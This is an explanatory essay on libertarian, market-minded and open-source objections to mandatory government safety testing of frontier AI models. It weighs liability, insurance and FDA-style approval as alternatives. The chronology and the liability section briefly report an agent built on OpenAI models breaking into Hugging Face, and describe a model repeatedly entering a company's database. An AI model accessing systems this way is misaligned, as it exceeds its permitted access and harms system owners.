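# Libertarian and open-source objections to government safety testing of AI models

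## What is government safety testing of AI models, and who objects to it?

In government safety testing of AI models, a public body, or someone working under its supervision, examines powerful AI systems for abilities that could help people do serious harm and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to prevent that harm. Pre-release testing happens before the public or outside customers get the model. It mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable of their time, which come from a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

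In the United States, a small office in the Commerce Department does much of this testing. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in late 2026. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. American developers have so far handed over their models voluntarily, at least formally. Several bills in Congress would require them to do so. Some objectors think such a requirement would be a mistake, and some think the present arrangement is already compulsory in practice.

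### What a test looks like

Testers use capability tests to assess what a model can do in the hands of someone with bad intentions, and safeguard tests to assess whether its refusals and filters hold up when someone asks for dangerous help. One set of questions can serve both purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI, a data and testing company, developed with the government centre. The questions avoid openly criminal requests and ask about things like how to synthesise a protein, where the same procedure can yield a useful or a harmful material.

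Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the set. On capability, the models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best about two thirds. On safeguards, models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it had a possible harmful use, and Scale found no sign that they refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

Scale keeps the questions private because models learn widely circulated tests, which inflates their scores. This is sound testing practice, but it leaves a developer who thinks the test is unfair with little evidence to challenge it. Once a model has a score, someone still has to decide how much chemistry knowledge is too much and what happens if the model exceeds that limit.

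### The ladder of government involvement

Testing arrangements differ most in what happens after a test. They fall into four levels, and many objections that sound general apply only to some of them.

Under the least restrictive form of testing, developers choose whether to let the government examine a model, and the government cannot block or delay its release. Voluntary agreements of this kind gave Commerce Department testers access to major Anthropic and OpenAI models before and after release. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a larger voluntary scheme. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), developers may give the government a 30-day window with a new model before other trusted partners receive it, and a classified benchmark of cyber abilities determines which models count as "covered frontier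 models". Urwin (2026), in *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, quotes the order's clause disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days after the signing, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model for a time, and many critics now put "voluntary" in quotation marks as a result.

A stricter form of testing is compulsory but gives the government no veto. The developer must submit the model but may release it whatever the testers find. The government gains knowledge and time to prepare, and the public gets a warning if officials publish the results. According to a summary in Fortune (2026), the AI Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require developers to submit their most advanced models for testing and risk assessment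 before deployment. Taken alone, that requirement is a compulsory test without a veto.

Higher still is a compulsory test with power to delay or block. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a clear example in November 2026, the American AI Security Act. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* sets out how it would work:

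- The developer gives the National Security Agency access to the model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans.
- The agency has 30 days, and may take 30 more, to look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
- Release then generally depends on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations.
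- If the agency misses its deadline, the developer may release anyway.

The strictest form of testing is a licence, or approval regime, which keeps a model off the market until a public body agrees to its release, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with new medicines. Under Gottheimer's bill, by contrast, an agency that misses its deadline loses its chance to intervene. In May 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that future models might have to go through a process until officials had proof of their safety, "just like an FDA drug". Encode AI, an advocacy group, reproduces the press report, which also records opposition from free-market think tanks, industry-aligned advisers and some academics.

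Complaints about delay have little force if a company may release a model whenever it likes, and the free-speech objection applies only if the government can hold a model back. Compliance costs begin once testing is mandatory, even if the government cannot hold back a model. The fear that officials will reward friends and punish enemies can apply to any form of testing, even the least restrictive.

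Governments can also license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess developers' safety practices. The power attached to their findings can vary. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have used this approach in two proposals. ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026) reports that their draft Great American AI Act would require developers to publish plans for containing catastrophic risk and undergo audits by these organisations. Under their later FRONTIER Act, an auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development.

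Supporters of compulsory testing disagree about this. In *Check Before Launch*, written for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) notes that neither text requires anyone to decide before release whether a model should go out at all, and he worries that auditors paid by the labs could become rubber stamps. Gottheimer thinks outside testers are useful but says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers.

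### Open-weight and closed models

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access through an app or a programming interface. Anyone may download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", though strictly an open-source model must come with more than its weights, such as the code and information about the training data.

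The difference matters for testing because no one can withdraw open weights once thousands of people have copied them. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off for every customer, and later restore it with tighter guardrails, only because the weights had never left its control. Supporters of testing conclude that a check on an open-weight model can work only before release. Open-source developers object that if the test examines safeguards that any user can remove, an honest developer may have no way to pass.

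### Who objects, and on what grounds

Libertarians object to making developers ask the government for permission. The best-known libertarian critics are the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, and the magazine *Reason*. In June 2026 the Cato Institute (2026) argued that entrepreneurs should be presumed free to use a general-purpose technology, with narrow responses to specific concerns such as cybersecurity. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Cato policy analyst Juan Londoño (2026) also expects an agency with power over releases to bring political punishment, legal uncertainty and regulatory capture, in which the regulated firms end up shaping the rules.

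In the same article, Londoño calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but he considers the White House's informal scheme worse in some respects, because a formal process must at least give reasons and hear appeals. He asks Congress for a statute limited to significant risks, with constitutional checks on the regulators. In August he criticized the secrecy of the testing framework, asking in the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* (2026) whether a lab that makes a false safety claim and still gets government approval would remain liable for the damage. Cato's 2026 writing therefore accepts some guardrails but not a general power to approve models, and *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It* (Schlott, 2026) shows that the institute's blog remains wary of regulating quickly.

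Market-minded policy groups, including the R Street Institute, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) and the Center for Data Innovation, reach similar conclusions by arguing from competition and growth. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer told a House hearing on behalf of R Street that firms with resources can get through paperwork that firms without them cannot. An essay in Lawfare, a law and security publication, adds that if early rules keep new entrants out, the remaining large firms have less reason to pursue technology that would upset their own business. These groups often tolerate voluntary testing. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, thinks labs could share models with CAISI a few weeks before release, and objects only to coercive authority. Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics welcomed Trump's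 order for rejecting mandatory licensing, but warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that classified benchmarks could still become a barrier that favours incumbents.

Lawyers at TechFreedom, a civil-liberties group that works on technology, object on First Amendment grounds. They argue that if publishing a model is a form of expression, then banning its publication until the government has examined it is a prior restraint, which American courts presume unconstitutional. The Civitas Institute raises a separate constitutional objection about presidential power. It cites Justice Jackson's 1952 opinion in the case where the Supreme Court refused to let President Truman seize steel mills, and argues that public anxiety does not excuse executive action without a legal basis. Congress could fix that problem by passing a law, but it could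 not fix a First Amendment violation that way.

Open-source developers have a narrower, more practical objection. They worry that a rule written for a company with a closed service would make it impossible to publish model weights. This concern was central to their fight against SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Companies with a financial stake are divided. An earlier draft of Trump's order would have allowed reviews of up to 90 days. AI Central's *Free to Build* relays reports that the White House shelved it after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both build frontier models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, and wrote in June 2026 that the release of unsafe models should be "blocked or reversed". Critics of regulatory capture are suspicious of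 his position. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his latest proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

Not all critics of the present system come from the right. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes it as de facto licensing without explicit authority from Congress, a complaint very close to Londoño's. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, argues that the opacity of neural networks limits what any test can establish, since even the labs cannot predict or explain every outcome.

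### Who favours compulsory testing

Supporters of mandatory government testing argue that the United States already checks cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and should do the same for models that could help someone mount a major cyberattack or build a biological weapon. They say voluntary testing isn't enough because labs can withdraw at any time, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to. Private testers also can't see the classified intelligence relevant to some of the worst risks. Finally, supporters argue that without a statute the government still intervenes, but improvises, as it did with Fable 5, on the basis of a phone call or a falling-out. This last argument is the strongest part of Sexton's memo because it answers libertarians on their own terms. If the real choice is between written and unwritten government power, a presumption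 in favor of freedom no longer decides the question.

Sexton concedes that frontier models appear every few months while agencies can take years to act, and that a future White House could misuse a power over model releases. He also concedes that the catastrophic harms were still theoretical when he wrote, though the cyber capabilities were already real. The comparison with cars and medicines is also less close than it appears, because regulators test those products for known kinds of injury.

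Gottheimer says his bill "isn’t about stopping AI or stifling innovation", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Nat Purser, whose research institute wants audits for every frontier developer, argues for acting quickly in Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) because oversight gets harder as models get more powerful. The public seems to agree. Urwin cites a Morning Consult poll in which 47 per cent of Republican voters strongly supported Trump's plan to test models before release and 5 per cent strongly opposed it, though it is hard to know how much of that support was for testing and how much was for Trump. Some politicians consider testing far too weak, including Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who want a permanent ban on superintelligent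 AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### Chronology, 2023 to December 2026

- October 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI.
- 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI began to give government testers early access to their models.
- September 2024: Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047.
- January 2025: President Trump rescinded Biden's order.
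- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* recalls.
- Autumn 2025: Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act.
- April 2026: Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, and limited it to trusted partners.
- 21 May 2026: Trump put off signing a broader testing order, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*.
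- 2 June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409.
- 4 June 2026: Obernolte and Trahan published the draft Great American AI Act.
- 12 June 2026: the government imposed export controls on Fable 5, which it later lifted.
- July 2026: OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
- 23 July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act.
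- 3 August 2026: the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary testing framework but did not disclose the text, as Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported.
- 14 September 2026: news emerged of a Senate draft with power to block unsafe models, which Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described.
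- September 2026: six technology chiefs signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats won both houses of Congress, by margins that Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.
- 10 November 2026: Gottheimer and Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act.
- 19 November 2026: Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave stricter state laws standing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
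- 30 November 2026: Amodei asked Congress for compulsory tests, run by state agencies or licensed third parties, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported from Greece.
- 4 December 2026: the Associated Press reported that lawmakers had no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain.

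## Why should releasing a model need no permission, and is liability for harm enough?

The fullest libertarian case against testing before release, Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), predates the AI models it is now applied to. What Thierer called "the permission question" is whether people who make things like taxi apps, drones and home genetic tests should need official approval before offering them to the public. He answered no, on the principle of permissionless innovation, under which anyone may try a new technology by default and the law deals with problems if they appear. People who answer yes usually rely on the precautionary principle, which Thierer defines as keeping an invention off the market until its developers prove that it will do no harm.

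### The burden of proof

The argument starts from a presumption like the one in a criminal trial. People may act without justifying themselves, and anyone who wants to stop them must give reasons and evidence. An approval regime reverses this by requiring the developer to show that a product nobody has yet used will not hurt anyone, which no finite set of tests can establish. Thierer applied the argument to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022), where he describes an invention under the precautionary principle as "guilty until proven innocent".

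Thierer also argues that requiring permission causes losses nobody sees, a point he takes from Frédéric Bastiat, the nineteenth-century French economist. When an official lets a dangerous product through, newspapers report the victims, but when he blocks a good one, the people it would have helped never find out. Thierer's example is the internet, where the rules barred commercial use until 1989. A 1982 handbook at MIT warned students that sending email for profit over ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, was illegal. The people who wrote those rules presumably meant well and had no way of knowing that they were holding back online shopping, among other things. Economists have tried to measure losses of this kind for medicines, but nobody can measure them for most technologies.

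Engineers find most faults by watching things fail in use, so a rule against trying something also stops people from learning how it fails. Thierer cites the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's point that people who must be sure of the outcome before they act will never act. He adds that rules set in advance target imaginary harms and also miss real ones, because regulators can only look for dangers that someone has already thought of.

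Defenders of precaution can fairly object that few of them ask for proof of harmlessness. The usual reference, the 1998 Wingspread Statement, which Thierer himself quotes, makes the much weaker demand that precautions be taken against threats to health or the environment even where scientists have not fully established cause and effect. *The Coward's Epistemology* (Capitalism Magazine, 2026) treats this weak version as almost trivially true and attributes the damage to the version regulators apply, in which the newcomer must demonstrate safety first.

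The argument from burden of proof applies fully to a licence, such as Hassett's "just like an FDA drug" approach, but only partly to milder schemes. Gottheimer's bill mostly leaves it to the National Security Agency to find a danger before its deadline, and a compulsory test with no veto doesn't require the developer to prove anything. A libertarian can still object to having to hand over the model under these schemes.

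### What an agency cannot know

The other half of the case comes from Friedrich Hayek's argument against central economic planning. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that the facts a planner needs are never all in one place. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows about opportunities that will be gone next week. Nobody can turn such knowledge into statistics and send it to a central board, so the decisions that depend on it have to stay with the "man on the spot". He learns the rest from prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price goes up, and thousands of people use less of it without learning why.

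A language model has a great many uses. A nurse, a tax adviser and a teenager learning to program each know what they would do with a better one, but none of them will take part when an agency decides whether to allow its release. The testers, meanwhile, will see the model's dangerous answers. An official weighing its benefits against its risks will therefore have decent evidence about the risks and almost none about the benefits.

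Daniel Lyons, a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, doubts that officials can know even the risks. In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) distinguishes risk, where one can estimate the odds, from uncertainty, where one cannot. A drug has a fixed chemistry, but a model's behaviour emerges from billions of parameters and a nearly endless range of inputs, and its own developers still cannot predict or eliminate its hallucinations. Lyons argues that a government certificate of safety would therefore give people false comfort.

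Hayek's "The Use of Knowledge in Society" is a strong argument against an agency that judges whether a model is worth releasing. It has much less force against the tests that governments actually run, which look for a short list of named dangers. Hayek conceded that a body of well-chosen experts may be in the best position to command scientific knowledge. Whether a model can take a novice through the synthesis of a nerve agent is a scientific question, and government weapons scientists know more about it than the "man on the spot" whose local knowledge Hayek otherwise favors.

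Lyons's point about uncertainty also counts against the alternative that he and other critics propose, which relies on juries and insurers. If nobody can foresee how a model will fail, a jury will struggle to say afterwards what its developer ought to have foreseen, and an insurer will struggle to price the policy.

### Courts in place of regulators

In Hayek's account, the man on the spot decides well because he can see from prices what his choices cost other people. No market prices the danger a model creates for strangers, so libertarians look to the law to price it through ex post liability, the duty to pay for harm after it has happened.

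Much of that law already exists. Fraud using a chatbot is still fraud, and federal law punishes breaking into computers, whatever the tool. The remedies Thierer lists include torts, class actions, contract law, consumer protection and some agencies' power to recall products. Townhall's *Here's What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like* (2026) quotes Judge Glock, research director of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, who compares an AI company to a trucking firm. If the firm's truck hits you, you sue, and it pays your medical bills and lost wages. Glock says an AI company should likewise pay if its product knocks out a power plant, and he would rather have companies worry about such bills than about satisfying "some federal regulator".

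Lyons gives the most complete version of the alternative. He argues that developers know their own models best, and that a company has reason to police itself because harming people loses it customers and damages its reputation. His example is Mythos, whose dangers Anthropic found and contained without any government mandate. When harm does occur, lawsuits reinforce these incentives and help show which abilities, uses and design choices injure people. Practitioners then base industry standards on these lessons and revise them as new cases come in. Lyons admits that this process is slower and messier than licensing, but he thinks it adapts better.

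There is some evidence that the process has started. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, from the free-speech group FIRE, cites a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. In one, a Florida pastor blames ChatGPT's medical advice for a pulmonary embolism. The suits are also making claims about company conduct public. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, describes a complaint from a family whose teenage son killed himself after long use of ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to beat a Google launch. A court has yet to test that allegation, but no regulator had put it on the record.

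The trouble with relying on liability is that it leaves out near misses. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident was a clear warning. But according to Townhall, Glock holds that there is no tort case without actual damages, though criminal liability might remain. Ramakrishnan describes the same gap with an example in which a model repeatedly gets into a company's database and breaks nothing, but the owner has to pay to find out what happened. A person who did that might be breaking federal hacking law, but tort law gives the owner no remedy. Because courts develop liability rules by deciding cases, they will learn little from near misses, which provide most of the available evidence about rare disasters.

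### When lawsuits control a danger

Economists have a standard way of choosing between lawsuits and safety rules. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) names four deciding factors: who knows more about the danger, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run. On this account, liability is suited to ordinary accidents, but the state should directly constrain activities that threaten serious harm to health or the environment.

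Shavell's theory lets the party that knows most about a risk choose its own precautions and makes it pay if it chooses badly. This seems to favour liability for AI developers, who build the models, have all the records and employ most of the experts. But Ramakrishnan points out that the threat of paying also gives a company a reason not to look for dangers, because a plaintiff could use an internal report that describes one. He argues that this problem is worse in AI than in most industries, because society depends on a handful of companies to discover risks that nobody understands well yet, such as help with biological weapons.

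Whether anyone will sue, and win, depends on the kind of harm. A family that blames a chatbot for a death knows whom to sue. A hospital that loses its records to an anonymous hacker abroad has to find out whether the hacker used a model, which one, and whether more care by the developer would have prevented the attack. The R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* argues that this is even harder when one firm builds the model, another adapts it and a third puts it into a product. Arbitration clauses also keep many consumer disputes out of court.

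Some opponents of regulation would narrow liability further on principle. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, notes that America shielded railways, electricity providers and telephone networks from most liability for what their customers did. In *Where We Are Headed (Part II)*, he wants similar treatment for AI developers, who would still be liable for their own misconduct or for a model that escaped from their computers. He adds in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that Covid vaccines, rocket launches and phone masts all had liability waivers. The free-speech group FIRE supports limits for a different reason. It cites a federal appeals court that refused to hold a publisher liable for a mushroom guide after readers who relied on it needed liver transplants, and it sees a similar case for protecting chatbots that merely give information.

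Each of these positions is reasonable on its own. Together they would remove developers' liability in many of the cases that pre-release testing is meant to catch, where a customer misuses a model to do something terrible. Someone who wants to shield developers from liability for misuse cannot also argue that lawsuits make testing for it unnecessary.

Market-minded critics disagree among themselves about the running costs of liability. R Street, where Thierer works, estimates that 70 to 80 cents of every dollar of American tort spending goes to lawyers and overhead, and argues that by the time courts produce a precedent, the technology has moved on. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* raises a similar concern about timing, since people have not yet settled what careful conduct with AI looks like. Economic theory lends these critics some support. In *An Activity-Generating Theory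 of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) show that when courts make mistakes, the unpredictability of lawsuits discourages firms from entering a market. Safety standards set in advance can then increase innovation, provided that firms that meet them get full or partial protection from suits, so relying on lawsuits after the fact is not necessarily the lighter burden.

### The firm that cannot pay

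Shavell's remaining question, whether the injurer can pay, does the most damage to the libertarian alternative, and arithmetic shows why.

Suppose a new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If the developer is worth $50 billion, the courts can take no more than that, and its expected liability is only $50 million. Now suppose a $200 million precaution would remove the danger. Society would benefit, since the precaution costs a fifth of the expected harm it prevents. But the firm would be spending $200 million to save $50 million, so it will refuse if it considers only its own finances.

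A firm generally has a reason to spend no more on preventing a disaster than the chance of the disaster multiplied by the damage or by the firm's own worth, whichever is smaller. Precautions that cost between $50 million and $1 billion would therefore be worth it to society, but the firm has no financial reason to take them. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Reputation doesn't help much, because a ruined name cannot cost the firm more than the same $50 billion, so the incentives Lyons treats as separate all have the same limit.

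Liability still has some effect. The firm will pay for any precaution that removes the whole risk for less than $50 million, and a round of tests may well cost less than that, since the entire American testing centre runs on $10 million a year. But the firm will skimp on the expensive precautions that a bad result calls for, such as delaying the release for months or dropping it.

The answer also depends on the firm's size. A firm worth more than $200 billion would pay for the precaution in the example, and the largest labs are now worth far more than that. Common Dreams cites a report that Anthropic is preparing a share offering at a valuation near $2 trillion, which on paper would cover the whole disaster. But a company's market value is mostly expected future profits, and it would collapse on the day of the disaster. Anthropic has also reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing,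 about 80 per cent of which it cannot cancel, so its suppliers would have large claims too.

Liability is weakest as a deterrent for small firms and developers who give their models away, because they are the most likely to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court awards. They are also the developers libertarians most want to protect from regulation.

A firm already in trouble may behave even worse. Ramakrishnan describes a developer that has caused more damage than it can pay for and is awaiting the verdict. Because it can lose nothing more from a second disaster and one big success might save it, it has a reason to race ahead. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

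### Insurance, heavier damages and prison

The best libertarian answer to this is compulsory insurance. Suppose the developer in the example had to carry $150 billion of cover on top of its own $50 billion. If the 1 in 1,000 chance is per year, a fair premium would be about $150 million a year. Adding the developer's own expected loss of $50 million would bring the total to $200 million, at which point the precaution would begin to pay for itself, so the cover need not reach the full $1 trillion. An insurer with that much at stake would also want to examine the model, and a developer that disliked its terms could go to a competitor, an option it doesn't have with a federal agency.

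Liability insurance encourages a precaution only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken it, since otherwise the premium stays the same either way. An insurer must also be willing to write the policy. Insurers set prices from past losses, and there have been no trillion-dollar AI losses to learn from. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, treat the availability of insurance as one of the key open questions. And a law that forbids release without a policy still requires developers to get permission, from an insurer. A libertarian might well prefer that to an agency, but that means conceding that someone should examine the model before release.

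Punitive damages, which a court adds on top of compensation, add no deterrent against the disaster itself, because compensation alone would take everything the firm has. They could help if courts imposed them for smaller accidents that gave warning of the large one. Suppose a $100 million accident of the same type has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, ten times that of the disaster. To make the $200 million precaution worthwhile, the award for that accident would have to be about $15 billion. The firm could pay that, but it is 150 times the damage, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards beyond a single-digit multiple will satisfy the Constitution.

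Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm even if it was careful. DT Next's editorial *Product liability* compares this to owning a tiger that bites a neighbour, where it makes no difference how well you trained or guarded it. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, which is hard to do. But strict liability doesn't raise the limit on what a firm can pay, and Ramakrishnan thinks the problem of insolvency is probably worse under strict liability than under negligence, where a careful firm owes nothing. Suppose a precaution costs $30 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it cuts the firm's expected bill from $50 million to $25 million, so the firm refuses. Under negligence, if the law counts the precaution as reasonable care, it cuts the bill to zero, so the firm buys it. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that strict liability could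 raise the cost of insurance so much that the people it protects end up worse off.

Criminal law is the one remedy that is not limited by how much money a company has. Common Dreams' *If the AI Executives Are Driving Drunk* argues that it is the simplest route because executives who face prison will take more care. The essay is not libertarian, but many libertarians would like its reasoning, since its author distrusts the officials who would run a federal regulator and has more faith in state prosecutors. But a reckless gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing harm will almost always cause none, and then there is nothing to prosecute. When harm does occur, the prosecutor usually has to prove that the executive knew of the danger, which gives executives another reason not to find out.

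Ramakrishnan would have legislatures deal with that last problem directly. A developer that had failed to investigate its risks, or had hired no credible independent evaluators, would pay extra damages, and after a catastrophe its directors could be personally liable. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, discusses a gentler version, in which developers who accept outside audits get immunity from some suits. Both ideas give developers a legal reason to test, and neither requires permission to release a model. A libertarian who accepts the arithmetic may find this the most attractive position. Ramakrishnan, however, concludes that liability alone is inadequate and in some respects perverse, and that frontier AI urgently needs regulation in advance.

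Shavell later modeled the choice between liability and regulation formally in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984). In the model, regulators err because they know too little about the risk, and liability falls short because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay in full. Shavell finds that using both is generally better than using either alone.

### Libertarians who make an exception

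Some people who dislike regulation have reached the same view of catastrophe without using the model. Ball calls himself a classical liberal and says he opposes almost all AI regulation, including letting juries second-guess software design. In *Before Leviathan Wakes* (Hyperdimensional, May 2026), he made one exception, for catastrophic misuse. His example is an attack that does $5 trillion of damage with a model from a company worth $800 billion. Because damages would bankrupt the company long before they reached $5 trillion, he sees little reason for it to spend money now on preventing the attack.

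Ball's other reasons are political. Defence against mass destruction is part of a state's job, and the security services will not ignore a technology that can be used as a weapon. He thinks that libertarians who deny the danger will only delay the state's involvement briefly, and that they should instead help write the limits on its role. He wants private institutions to stand between the government and the labs, so that officials have some control over frontier models but cannot take them over.

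Thierer has always made an exception. In 2022 he accepted the strictest precautionary controls for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and he cited nuclear and chemical technology as cases where some limits are right. Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation* describes the same exception but keeps the burden of proof on the regulator, who must show that a development could have such consequences. A 1 in 1,000 chance is hardly "highly probable", and Thierer thinks the vast majority of AI systems don't come close to meeting these criteria. A few models might, though, and he and Ball disagree largely about how many.

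Somebody then has to find out which models are dangerous, and the obvious way is to test them. This puts libertarians in a difficult position, because they ask the government for evidence of danger but object to the tests that would produce it. They can reply that the police may not search a house to find out whether they had grounds for searching it. On that view, officials must build their case from published research, incidents and whatever developers choose to show them.

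## What does drug approval show about the cost of testing before release?

A firm that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must first produce evidence about its effects, and the FDA can keep the drug off the market until that evidence satisfies it. The government therefore doesn't have to wait for incidents or rely on what companies choose to publish. Both sides of the AI argument cite the FDA. Supporters of testing like that it makes companies find out what their products do, while critics blame it for the deaths of patients who were waiting for drugs. Economists have been measuring the FDA's effects for more than fifty years, so this part of the argument can draw on quantitative estimates.

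### How a drug reaches the market

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call the FDA's system approval regulation, meaning required testing combined with a veto. Daniel Carpenter is a Harvard political scientist who has written at length about the agency. A company tests a new molecule on animals, then on healthy volunteers to see whether it is toxic, then on patients to see whether it is safe and works. The FDA follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the company and bases its decision on an enormous file. It can tell the company how to run a trial because it can refuse the drug. After approval, it can order more trials, collect reports of side effects and withdraw the drug.

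Kevin Hassett made his "just like an FDA drug" remark on Fox Business on 6 May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reported that the administration wanted a vetting system to protect business and government networks from models like Mythos. The FDA comparison was a poor description of what followed. Both the draft order that leaked later in May and the order Trump signed in June ruled out a licence, as Lennett (2026) notes in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. According to Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, the draft also gave the testing to the National Security Agency, so an intelligence agency would have done the work that scientists do at the FDA.

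The United States has never had an agency that approves AI models before release, as the FDA does for drugs. The evidence from drug approval applies mainly to proposals from some legislators, such as the Senate draft that would let the government block unsafe models.

### Two ways to be wrong

An agency that controls releases can approve something harmful, or it can refuse or delay something good. The second mistake causes the unseen losses Bastiat wrote about. Critics of the FDA call the patients who died waiting for a drug's approval the "invisible graveyard", a phrase that Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* applies to AI. An official who will be blamed for a harmful approval but not for a delay has a reason to ask for one more trial. Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) quotes two Hoover Institution scholars who wrote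 that a fearful regulator demands unnecessary tests "to provide himself with cover should anything go wrong".

The critics' standard example is propranolol, the first widely used beta blocker. The FDA approved it in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until years later. *Out of Control* cites estimates that delays in approving this drug and related ones caused thousands of deaths a year.

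The asymmetry is real, but its strength depends on who loses from the delay. In 1988 more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists protested outside the FDA because they knew which drugs they were waiting for. In AI, the obvious losers from a delay include companies whose owners can call the president. After such calls in May 2026, Trump postponed even a voluntary order, saying that it "could have been a blocker". Much of the pressure on American officials that year was towards release. A disaster could quickly reverse that, roughly as happened with drugs.

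### Peltzman's study of the 1962 amendments

Before 1962 the FDA had at most 180 days to reject a new drug, and it could do so only if the company had not adequately shown it was safe. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on companies that sold slightly altered drugs at high prices on exaggerated claims. Then European mothers who had taken thalidomide gave birth to deformed babies. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the existing law, though some doctors had received it for experimental use. Congress still passed Kefauver's amendments, which required proof that a drug worked, removed the 180-day limit and gave the agency control over how companies ran their trials.

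Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many drugs with new chemical formulas companies would have launched if Congress had not changed the law in 1962. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted an equation that predicted each year's launches from the number of prescriptions sold, spending on doctors' services and the stock of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962, the equation predicted about 41 launches a year, but companies actually launched about 16.

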